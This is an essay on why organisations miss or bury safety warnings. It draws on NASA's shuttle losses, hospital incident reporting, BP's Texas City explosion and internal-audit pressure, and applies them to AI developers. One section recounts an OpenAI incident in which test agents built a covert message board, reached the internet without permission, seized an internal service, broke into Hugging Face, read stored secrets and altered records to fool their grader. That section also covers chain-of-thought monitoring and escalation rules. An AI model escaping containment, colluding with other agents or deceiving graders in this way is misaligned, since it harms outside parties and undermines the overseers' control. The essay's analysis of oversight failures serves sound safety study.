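In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch. Foam had been coming off for years and, like the O-ring damage, had come to be treated as routine. A few days after the disaster, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the probable cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

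The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that some engineers' concerns about the foam strike never got a proper hearing while the shuttle was in orbit. Vaughan, who worked on the Board's staff, attributes this to hierarchy, differences in power and a management team that stuck to its protocol when it needed to listen to lower-ranking staff. In its 2003 report, the Board blamed barriers that "stifled professional differences of opinion" and an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules. It also found that schedule pressure directly affected how managers handled the foam strike.

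The Columbia accident is fairly good evidence that the organisation mattered more than the individuals. After Challenger, the managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA started recording every anomaly and let engineers take part in the whole launch review. Seventeen years later, it made much the same mistake. This evidence is limited because budget cuts undid some of the reforms and NASA never gave its new safety office all the authority that investigators had recommended. The Board's agreement with Vaughan is also not entirely independent, because she helped write its report.

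The two cases differ in how far the engineers got in raising their concerns. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned managers about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade them that flying was unsafe. NASA in effect asked for proof that the launch was dangerous, when it could have asked for proof that it was safe. Someone at an AI developer chooses between the same two standards, perhaps without realising it, whenever an ambiguous alert comes in during a test.

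### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Shuttle disasters are too rare to show how often staff fail to report what they see. Hospitals provide better evidence because investigators can read patients' records and find harm that nobody reported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, got its figures this way.

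Investigators took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records. Doctors then examined 420 suspicious cases and identified 302 instances in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators asked the hospitals which of these their incident reporting systems had captured, and received answers about 293.

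Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the 293 events, or 14%. They had reported just two of the 18 that led to permanent disability or death. Hospital administrators gave their view of why staff had not reported the rest:

| Outcome or reason | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff reported the event | 14% |
| Staff usually report this type of event, but not this time | 25% |
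| Nobody had made a perceptible error | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put the harm right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| It happens frequently | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared only after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| Staff did not see it as reportable, for no stated reason | 2% |

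The administrators judged that staff had not considered 62% of all events reportable. Expected side effects and frequent events, which resemble the routine signs at NASA, together account for 20%. Staff reported only one of 17 events involving catheters but every patient fall in the sample, since falls are a frequent focus of hospital safety work. People at an AI developer might similarly report a leaked password at once but not an agent that cheats on a test in an interesting new way.

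If staff had reported every event of the types they normally report, the share reported would have risen only to 38%. To raise it further, hospitals would have had to change what staff consider harm. The reasons come second-hand from administrators, who may have found it easier to believe that staff were confused than afraid of them. Some hospitals may also have failed to find or hand over reports after two years, which would make the 14% a little too low.

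The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals captured about half of harm events, a much higher share than in the earlier study. Some of the improvement may come from a wider count, because the follow-up also included harm that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance systems. Hospitals still commonly missed events because they defined harm too narrowly.

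AI developers could run the same kind of study on themselves. They keep logs of what their agents do, and often of the agents' written reasoning, which could serve in place of the medical records. Reviewers would take a random sample, count the cases of serious misbehaviour and check how many staff had reported. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched millions of its models' past runs for misbehaviour. It published graphs of how the rates changed during training, but not how many cases staff had noticed and passed on at the time.

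### What OpenAI staff saw, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, gives dates for much of what staff noticed. The company had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work alone, without open internet access. The agents set up a message board where they shared what they learned, and they eventually broke into Hugging Face, apparently to improve their test results.

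| Date in 2026 | What happened | Distance from the 19 July alert |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | About 54 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 22 days before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders open a security incident and find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service | 14 days before |
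| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs | 12 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 8 to 6 days before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | 3 days before |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | 2 days before |
| 19 July | A new alert leads responders to start stopping the tests | Same day |
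| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | 1 day after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 2 days after |

The responders on 27 June knew about a message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response".

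They were dealing with an outage and a hijacked service, which look a lot like one of Turner's decoys. They handled both competently, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and reporting the flaw they had found to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the repair removed the sign of the larger problem. The tests restarted, and within about a day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

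The earlier signs may also have seemed routine. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, a long-standing problem, and it affects all the leading language models. METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. ExploitGym measures hacking, so an alert about hacking could have looked like a normal result of the test. OpenAI hasn't given this as the reason for the decision on 27 June, but it would be an understandable one.

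### Which step failed

The clearest failure was in escalation. By 5 July, people at OpenAI had separately seen forbidden internet access, agents communicating with each other and agents in control of an internal service, but nobody in charge of the response knew about all three. Each observation had a fairly harmless explanation on its own. Together they meant that a group of capable hacking agents could cooperate and get out, and it is hard to believe that anyone who knew about all three would have restarted the tests within two days.

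The on-call staff on 27 June settled the matter at their own level, probably because they had only partly recognised the hazard. An employee who thinks an agent has done something odd but minor has no particular reason to wake an executive. NASA's project teams similarly settled the question of O-ring damage before it reached the launch review.

OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident, though it also emphasises a gap in monitoring. It had built monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These covered many training runs and most internal coding, but not the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

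That estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying this incident. More importantly, staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. They might have responded the same way to another alert around 9 July. Better monitoring would have helped most if the staff who received the alerts had also had a reason to treat them differently.

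The decisive alert was partly luck. It was triggered by the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI that day, the company might have first learned what had happened from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

### Blindness or concealment

The evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI did not know it was responsible for the attack itself. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, which would have been strange and risky if it had known this. It informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. The agents, however, did deliberately try to conceal some of their actions by altering records of them to fool the automatic grader. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors read.

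The weeks before the attack are harder to judge. Some staff knew in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, which was already a hazard to outsiders. On 26 May, agents began creating files on Hugging Face's platform under other people's accounts, though it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this at the time. It is also unclear whether the staff who saw the first signs told a manager and, if they did, whether the manager decided that the tests were too valuable to interrupt.

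OpenAI's account doesn't rule this out. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware, but doesn't say what research managers knew. The 27 June alert, probably the most embarrassing fact in the story, appears in the body of the technical report but not in its table of key events or in the company's blog post of the same day. The technical report says early signs "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post says they "should have".

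However, OpenAI itself published the May sighting and the June alert. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions in the first days, saying the investigation was still going on. OpenAI published a detailed account about five weeks later. A company trying to hide its mistakes would have had little reason to include the on-call decision, unless it expected the story to come out anyway.

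Outside investigators haven't established whether OpenAI concealed the warning signs or failed to recognise them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers only the agents' conduct, and only from 26 June onwards. Internal messages from May and June would be much better evidence. Concealment would be indicated if someone warned a senior manager and was then told to keep the tests running quietly, whereas a note describing the message board as a curiosity would indicate that staff failed to recognise the danger. Such messages may yet come out, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

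Until then, structural secrecy best describes what happened in June and early July. The facts were available inside the company and nobody is known to have suppressed them, but because of how the work was divided, the people who could have stopped the tests permanently didn't see how serious the facts were.

### OpenAI's new rules for escalation

OpenAI's most concrete change reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers could not meet. When OpenAI's monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, an automatic system pages security and research staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

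On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging such activity. If the decision took another 30 minutes, a pause could come within about an hour, which could limit this kind of access.

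The price is a lot of unnecessary pauses, if dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 test runs are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It will flag 95 dangerous runs and 999 harmless ones, so the chance that a given alert is real is

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%.

If staff know nothing else about the alert, pausing is worthwhile on average when the harm it would prevent if the alert were real is more than about 11.5 times the harm the pause would cause (1 ÷ 0.087). The harm from an attack on another company would usually be well above that threshold. But with these invented numbers, staff would also see more than ten false alarms for every real one, and each false alarm would end harmlessly, just as shuttle flights kept returning safely. After a few months, responders may declare an alert false in much less than 30 minutes.

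Whether a warning is passed upward also depends on what staff count as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. Under the new rule, someone in their place could still dismiss an alert because its cause is known. OpenAI is therefore drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate whatever the explanation. It includes attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting around another organisation's security. The first two fit what staff saw in May and June.

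The company also plans to specify which teams must join the response and who can stop a run, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts might have helped on 7 July if the person with that authority had also heard about the message board. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It made these changes while part of its training was paused.

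The Inspector General recommended a similar remedy to hospitals, a list of events that staff might need to report. This is sensible for the 62% of harm that staff hadn't thought reportable, but such lists tend to describe the last accident. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. If a sign fits none of OpenAI's categories, the first person who finds it odd but minor would again not pass it on.

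## When safety work produces reassurance instead of findings

OpenAI's staff did at least find warning signs in May and June 2026. A safety department can be well staffed and busy all year and find very few. Its staff write procedures, rerun standard tests, prepare documents for regulators and sit in review meetings. Someone requested each of these tasks, and some are necessary, but a person can do them all well without ever finding a hazard the company didn't already know about.

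### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define safety work as activity inside an organisation whose main purpose is to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mostly a performance, which may or may not prevent injuries. Prevention is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, so evidence of safety work substitutes for evidence of prevention.

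Rae and Provan don't accuse anyone of fraud, because safety work may be necessary to a company even when it prevents no harm. A company that did none couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and would eventually have to stop doing business.

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) list four things that affect safety directly: the surroundings, the people nearby, the way someone does the task, and the tools. A written risk assessment affects safety only indirectly. Someone has to read it, think differently because of it, and act differently. If any of these steps fails, the assessment doesn't make the work safer, even if the document itself is good.

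Their model divides safety work into four kinds. The purposes below follow the summary in *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | Purpose | Ordinary example | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that people value safety and achieve it | A "safety moment" at the start of a meeting | An executive opens a launch meeting with a reminder of the company's mission |
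| Demonstrated | To prove safety to outsiders | A method statement that staff keep for the inspector | A summary of test results for a regulator |
| Administrative | To set safety rules and follow them | Keeping the safety records up to date | Updating the risk register before a review |
| Physical | To change the work environment | Shoring up the sides of a deep trench | Cutting off a test agent's internet access |

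*Smoke Screen Safety* argues that safety is about helping people tackle risk, not any of these things. The objection has some merit, since a useful conversation between two worried colleagues doesn't fit neatly into any row.

Safety work that starts as a search for hazards can also turn into paperwork. A "Take 5" is a short pause to look for dangers before starting a job. Once a company requires a written record of it, Provan says, filling in the form becomes the task. An apprentice sits in the truck and completes it while the rest of the crew sets up the job, and then everyone initials it.

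The paperwork takes time from other work. Provan and Rae have seen supervisors who used to spend the whole day with their teams now spend half of it preparing documents for the next day. The paperwork also makes workers cynical. Workers who know that most of the forms exist to protect the company are less likely to believe a manager who says a particular form really matters.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, studied how safety staff spend their time. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing. The staff concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. Although their official job is to prevent harm, the researchers found no work by these staff that aimed to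 reduce the risks to workers. The sample was small, however, and engineers or line managers may have been reducing those risks.

Some evidence points the other way. *The Value Statement for the OHS Professional* (2013), from the Australian OHS Education Accreditation Board, describes a literature search that found 58 articles on whether safety professionals make a difference. Two of them gave strong evidence that they do. Both were studies of the construction industry, according to INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organisations, and both linked a suitably qualified in-house professional to fewer deaths and injuries. Safety staff can evidently save lives, but two strong studies are few for a profession that dates from the early 1900s.

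### What shapes a safety professional's job

The same search suggested that knowledge may be of little use to a safety professional who can't influence senior managers. Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed more than 100 publications to see what else shapes the role. They grouped the 25 factors they found as institutional, relational or individual. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), the institutional factors include the law, the company's financial objectives and the way it measures safety. Decision rights and relationships with managers are relational, while beliefs about safety and understanding of risk are individual. The 2017 review found little empirical research on what safety professionals do, so its list is a better guide to what might matter than to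 how much each factor matters.

The review also describes four ways safety staff relate to their colleagues, depending on how firmly the staff hold a view and whether they have the right to decide.

| | Few decision rights | More decision rights |
|---|---|---|
| Firm view | Challenge: argue with the manager who decides | Authority: impose the answer |
| Flexible view | Influence: help the manager find a safer way | Alliance: use the power sparingly and keep goodwill |

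Most safety professionals have few decision rights, according to *What Is the Role of a Safety Professional?*, an interview with Provan by Safety Labs by Slice. They can usually decide who needs safety training or how to classify an incident, but not how many people work a shift or which equipment to buy. Provan recommends that they use influence and alliances rather than confrontation. For example, a flexible safety professional might gain some goodwill by approving a project that meets nine of its ten safety criteria, if missing the tenth does not pose a very high risk and a delay would wreck the budget.

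That is probably good advice most of the time. But NASA's standards declined through a series of small approvals like this one that seemed reasonable, and a tester with an unwelcome finding sometimes has to insist on the tenth criterion.

Outside demands can also turn the job towards paperwork, even if nobody decides that finding hazards is unimportant. *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional* (Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues, 2022) followed up the 25 factors. According to the Safety and Health Innovation Network's summary, regulation made managers keener to demonstrate compliance, which changed what they expected of safety staff. The job came to centre on showing compliance to protect the organisation from prosecution.

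Companies also reward the output they can see. A senior safety professional told Provan that the most valuable part of the job was about 20 conversations a week, which passed information between departments and prevented problems. The company couldn't see those conversations, but it was upset when a report due on Wednesday arrived on Thursday. Provan thinks safety staff should start each week with half their time free to walk around and follow up weak signals, though most people who hear this suggestion call it a pipe dream.

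Provan gives the example of the Moura mine in Queensland, which had passed many audits before a disaster in the 1990s. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins concluded that an experienced visitor with a blank sheet of paper would have known within half a day what needed doing. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but a blank sheet doesn't limit the visitor to items chosen in advance.

### Counting injuries

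A company that wants to know whether its safety work is succeeding may count injuries. The official count, however, is the product of two numbers:

recorded injuries = actual injuries × share that people report.

Workers sometimes report only a small share of what goes wrong. Field workers at a company that Provan advised said, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." They would report broken equipment that the engineers were bound to notice, and nothing else. Staff in the American hospital study reported only 14% of the harm.

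A bonus for a low injury count rewards workers for reporting fewer injuries as well as for having fewer. Suppose 40 people a year get hurt at a site and workers report 75% of the injuries, or 30. The company then offers everyone a bonus if the count stays below 20. If workers respond by reporting only 45%, the count falls to 18 and the company pays the bonus. Recorded injuries fall by 40%, although 40 people still got hurt. The company also loses 12 reports, any of which might have pointed to a faulty machine.

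Injuries can go unreported without anyone falsifying records. A worker with a sprained wrist may not want to cost the rest of the crew their bonus. Fractures are harder to hide, so they offer a rough check. If recorded sprains halve while recorded fractures stay the same, reporting has probably changed more than the work has. An AI developer that tied bonuses to a low number of safety incidents would give its staff a similar reason to classify an agent's escape as a software fault.

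### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

Even a count made honestly can measure the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, during the restart of a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, a tower overfilled, and flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, the liquid in the tower was 158 feet deep at 1:04 that afternoon, but the control system showed the operators 7.9 feet.

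BP's managers also had a misleading measure of safety. On the Board's recommendation, BP formed and funded an independent panel under James A. Baker III, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety hazards cause slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety hazards, such as leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure, can cause explosions that kill many people.

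BP had concentrated on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. It took the improvement as a sign that it was also managing process safety acceptably, which the Panel said helped create "a false sense of confidence". Personal injuries and process accidents have different causes, so a company can easily reduce one without reducing the other. Handrails and driving courses, for example, prevent many injuries but do not repair a corroded pipe.

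A lack of explosions isn't very reassuring either, because major accidents are rare even at dangerous plants. Suppose that one refinery has a 2% chance of a major accident each year and another has a 0.2% chance. The probabilities that they get through ten years without one are

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 and 0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

The first refinery is ten times as dangerous as the second, but the second is only about 1.2 times as likely to go a decade without an accident. Someone who didn't know which refinery was which would learn very little from ten years without an accident.

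The Panel found that BP had active programmes for analysing process hazards at all five refineries, but the system as a whole didn't ensure that staff identified hazards adequately or analysed them rigorously. Corporate managers had also overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, and the Panel thought this may have made process safety worse.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, also paid less attention to rarer catastrophes because it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. CBS News reported that the agency had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the plant had had several fatal accidents over 30 years.

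Audits and studies of Texas City had reached BP executives in London, according to EHS Today's *CSB*, an account of the Board's conclusions. Merritt, the Board's chair, said that BP hadn't recognised the warning signs because it was fixed on injury rates as a measure of risk. If she is right, a reassuring number both takes the place of missing findings and makes the findings that do reach executives look less serious.

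The Panel's terms of reference barred it from investigating the causes of the explosion, so its evidence can't show that the injury figures were among them. The Board did investigate the causes, and its conclusions are consistent with the Panel's evidence. Understanding Society's *The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019) reproduces the Board's conclusions that BP's management measured and rewarded personal safety rather than process safety, and that the refinery didn't encourage people to report bad news.

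### Test suites, model documentation and safety frameworks

Benchmark scores could mislead an AI developer in much the same way. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the industry equates good results on tests for bias, toxicity or alignment with safety. A test describes a model under particular conditions, but harm also depends on who uses the model, what it is connected to and who monitors it.

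One healthcare model used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but the measure they chose hid it. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated how much help they needed.

The tester with the dangerous laboratory procedure could run into the same problem. Suppose the company's test suite contains 1,000 direct requests for dangerous instructions, and the model refuses 990 of them. Expanding the suite to 10,000 direct requests would measure the refusal rate more precisely and look more impressive in a report, but it still wouldn't test how the model responds to split-up questions.

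A safety test can be the source of the danger. ExploitGym was safety work, and OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment. A score for hacking skill doesn't measure how well that environment contains the agents.

One way to tell whether safety work does more than reassure is to ask which result would change the model, its safeguards or its release. If nobody can name one, the work is probably social, demonstrated or administrative. The same test or document can pass or fail this check, depending on how people use it.

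| | Mostly reassurance if | More likely to surface a hazard if |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Every model faces the same questions and passes | Testers have time to try what the suite leaves out, and a bad result has consequences |
| Model documentation | Staff write it after the decision to release, for outside readers | Staff write it during development, and colleagues use it to question decisions |
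| Safety framework | It covers only dangers that the company already knows how to test for | It makes someone responsible for looking beyond the list |

Kroll and colleagues point out that a large volume of irrelevant or incorrect documentation can be worse than none, because it hides where people used their discretion or where risk built up. The same is true of test results. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a voluntary test is if leaders routinely ship products that fail it, especially when those leaders can point to "miles of passing results" from other tests.

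Their paper argues from past disasters and doesn't measure how often any of this happens at AI companies. Finding that out requires looking at the people who do the work.

### Studies of AI governance staff

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a small AI startup where Jarvers was the AI governance officer. In November 2025, eight of its staff (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the EU's AI Act. The researchers surveyed the staff before and after the session, kept the group's notes, and had an outsider help run the session and observe it.

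The staff charted each requirement by impact and effort. They rated requirements that helped users or developers as high-impact. Logging rated well because the team already wanted logs for tracing errors, which it had previously had to reconstruct from customers' incomplete descriptions. The staff placed technical documentation and formal risk management in the low-impact, high-effort corner, which the researchers labelled the "Money Pit". Developers called the documentation's benefits beyond compliance "negligible".

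The verdict on risk management is the most worrying because this requirement is supposed to uncover hazards. The developers looked for risks informally when they tested and debugged their software, but they saw the formal process as something for auditors. The company held a certificate for its AI management system, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that such a certificate doesn't automatically make developers aware of what the law requires of a particular product. After the workshop, seven of the eight agreed that governance competes with product quality for time and resources.

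A study of eight people at one startup can't reveal much about a frontier developer with specialised safety teams. The company's products weren't in the AI Act's high-risk categories, and the participants may have been polite to a colleague. The study also recorded what staff thought of the requirements, not whether meeting them uncovered any hazards. Still, it offers a plausible account of how paperwork becomes empty, in which people put little into forms they think are for somebody else.

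Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos cite earlier research on the governance staff themselves. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers, who lack formal authority, have to rely on diplomatic persuasion and take personal risks when they press their case. Deng and colleagues described translating between departments as work that other teams don't understand and that leads to frustration and burnout. Provan's safety professionals were in a similar position, as their most useful conversations also went unseen.

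Consulting outsiders can also produce reassurance instead of findings. Kroll and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kallina and colleagues of how the US AI industry involves the people its products affect. Companies mostly used these consultations to collect commercially relevant concerns, overwhelmingly began them late in development, and rarely included people who would be affected by a product without using it. A developer could hold many such consultations without hearing about hazards that its customers don't notice.

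### What the routines are good for

A dull document can still bring a hazard to light. A form with a space for known dangers gives the tester an occasion to mention the split-up questions, and perhaps a duty to, since leaving the space empty would create a false record. With a scheduled review, the tester doesn't have to decide whether the matter is worth a meeting. If something goes wrong later, investigators can use these documents to find out who knew what. OpenAI could search its models' past runs after the Hugging Face incident only because it had kept records of them.

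Kroll and colleagues accept much of this. They call documentation necessary for a working safety process but never enough by itself, and compare it to the flight recorders that investigators look for after a crash. Provan and Rae don't want to abolish the rules. Provan told the inspectors that anyone working five metres up should have to wear a harness, and that rules like this are only a small part of what companies have built in the name of compliance.

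The best routines commit managers to a course of action before they know what they will have to give up. Kroll and colleagues take an example from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate, and if a service exceeds this "error budget", they have to delay launching new features. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. Companies have good commercial reasons to avoid outages, but less reason to bind themselves over a hazard that mostly threatens other people.

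A routine can also find a hazard and still end up producing reassurance. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test with its own models and found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and collapsed in a run on its deposits. The test had given the bank a record of the risk and a chance to act, but the revised model would have reassured anyone who read it later.

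### Where the comparison with industry is weak

Refineries can agree on what counts as an injury such as a broken arm, but AI developers have no standard definition of an incident or standard way of counting the occasions on which one could have happened. BP was misled by a long series of improving injury rates, which AI developers don't have. But the lack of statistics probably makes Rae and Provan's argument stronger. AI developers have plenty of evidence of safety work, and the harder it is to measure safety itself, the more a company has to rely on that evidence.

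The work also differs. A safety adviser at a refinery mostly advises the people who run the plant, while many safety staff at AI developers work directly on the dangerous object, the model. They attack it, measure what it can do and build its safeguards. Physical safety work is therefore probably a larger share of their work than it was for the 12 people Provan and colleagues followed, so that study's results may make AI safety teams look worse than they are.

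The hazards also change with each model. A refinery's pipes corrode in much the same way from year to year, so its staff can learn which inspections are worth doing. At an AI developer, a test that was demanding for the last model may be trivial for the next. Good results therefore become outdated sooner, and it is hard to decide which routines to drop.

Suppose that a developer has run the same check on 20 models, and that the check has never changed a decision. At the usual 95% confidence level, this is still compatible with a check that would matter for up to about 14% of models, since

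0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a developer releases a major model about every 110 days, those 20 trials would take six years, and by then nobody would be using the models from the first trials. The developer can get an answer sooner by planting a fault, such as training a version of the model to answer split-up questions, and seeing whether the check catches it.

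## Who the unit reports to, and pressure to change its findings

Whoever sets a safety unit's budget, decides its promotions and chooses its projects can affect what it finds without ordering anyone to drop a finding. For example, planting a fault in a model is a good way to test a safety check, but someone has to approve the time and money, and the result may embarrass that person. Most of the unit's work depends on approvals like this.

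Instead of suppressing the finding about the dangerous laboratory procedure, a manager who dislikes it can ask the tester for another round of checks, move the tester to a different project next quarter, or choose a more agreeable successor when the tester leaves. Each decision has an innocent explanation, which the manager may well believe.

Extra checks can do a lot of damage by themselves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a manager accepts welcome findings at once but sends unwelcome ones back for three more reviews. If each review has a 20% chance of turning up some reason to downgrade a finding, the share that survives all three is

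0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

Even though every reviewer is honest, about half of the unwelcome findings disappear and the rest arrive late. To notice this, an investigator would have to compare how the manager treats welcome and unwelcome findings, because no single review would reveal it.

### The argument for internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier developers need internal audit because their boards know too little. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. This is a principal-agent problem, in which the board (the principal) is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives (its agents) have most of the information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief auditor tells it how far to trust that report, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed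 method.

Schuett expects three benefits. First, auditors could find risk management that doesn't work. They could examine how staff decide which tests to run, and sit in on discussions of the results, where the people who built a model have strong incentives to play down a worrying score. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework even when that means an expensive pause.

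The second benefit is a better-informed board. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information and lied to them. Altman returned within days, and most of those directors left. The episode shows how serious the consequences can be when a board believes it hasn't been told something important, though Schuett doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

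Third, auditors could be a contact point for worried employees. If a research lead threatened to fire a tester for objecting to a release, the tester could tell the auditors, who could tell the board. The auditors would be more independent of management than other departments, and sensitive technical details would stay inside the company. Schuett concedes that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

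Schuett also admits three limits. Audits add friction and could delay a release by weeks or months. Their value depends on the auditors, and few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them.

A company can deal with the first two limits by accepting some delay and training its auditors. Capture is more serious because it can reverse the benefits. Captured auditors would overlook the flawed test and reassure the board about it, and they might tell the research lead who had complained. Directors with a reassuring audit report may also ask fewer questions than directors with no report. Schuett recommends adding outside auditors and testers, but an outside auditor has a similar problem if the audited company pays for the audit. Any estimate of how much internal audit would help therefore depends a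 good deal on how well auditors withstand pressure elsewhere.

### How often auditors come under pressure

In 2015 Patricia Miller, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, published a survey for the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. They had questioned 494 heads of internal audit in North America, according to FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015). The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* reports that nearly 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49% said they had been told to stay out of high-risk areas. Nearly 32% had been told to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

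The 49% may be the most important of these figures for surfacing hazards, because an auditor who never looks has no finding to report. An auditor who has to modify a finding still knows what it was and can tell someone later.

The Journal of Accountancy reports that some heads of audit heard they would be fired. Others saw their budgets or staff shrink and took this as pressure, which is harder to prove. In other cases the auditor and the executive resolved the disagreement by talking. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* quotes Rittenberg as saying that the pressure came from all parts of the organisation, including chief executives.

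The Institute of Internal Auditors' worldwide survey, which was much larger and took place the same year, produced a lower figure. It is also the source of the figure on how many organisations follow the three lines model. Of its 14,518 respondents, 10,055 answered the question about pressure. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that 23% said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, while 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg adds the two groups to get 34%, reasoning that people who won't answer may feel intimidated. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, suggests that the true prevalence could be far greater than 23%.

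Rank and region explain little of the gap between 23% and 55%. Among heads of audit worldwide, 29% reported pressure and 5% declined to answer, so the total would be 34% even if everyone who declined had been under pressure. Among North American auditors of all ranks, 25% reported pressure and 6% declined to answer. The wording probably explains some of the rest. The worldwide survey asked about valid findings and significant changes, so an argument over a sentence in an important report would be more likely to count as pressure in the North American survey. Heads of audit with a bad experience may also have been more likely to answer a survey about pressure.

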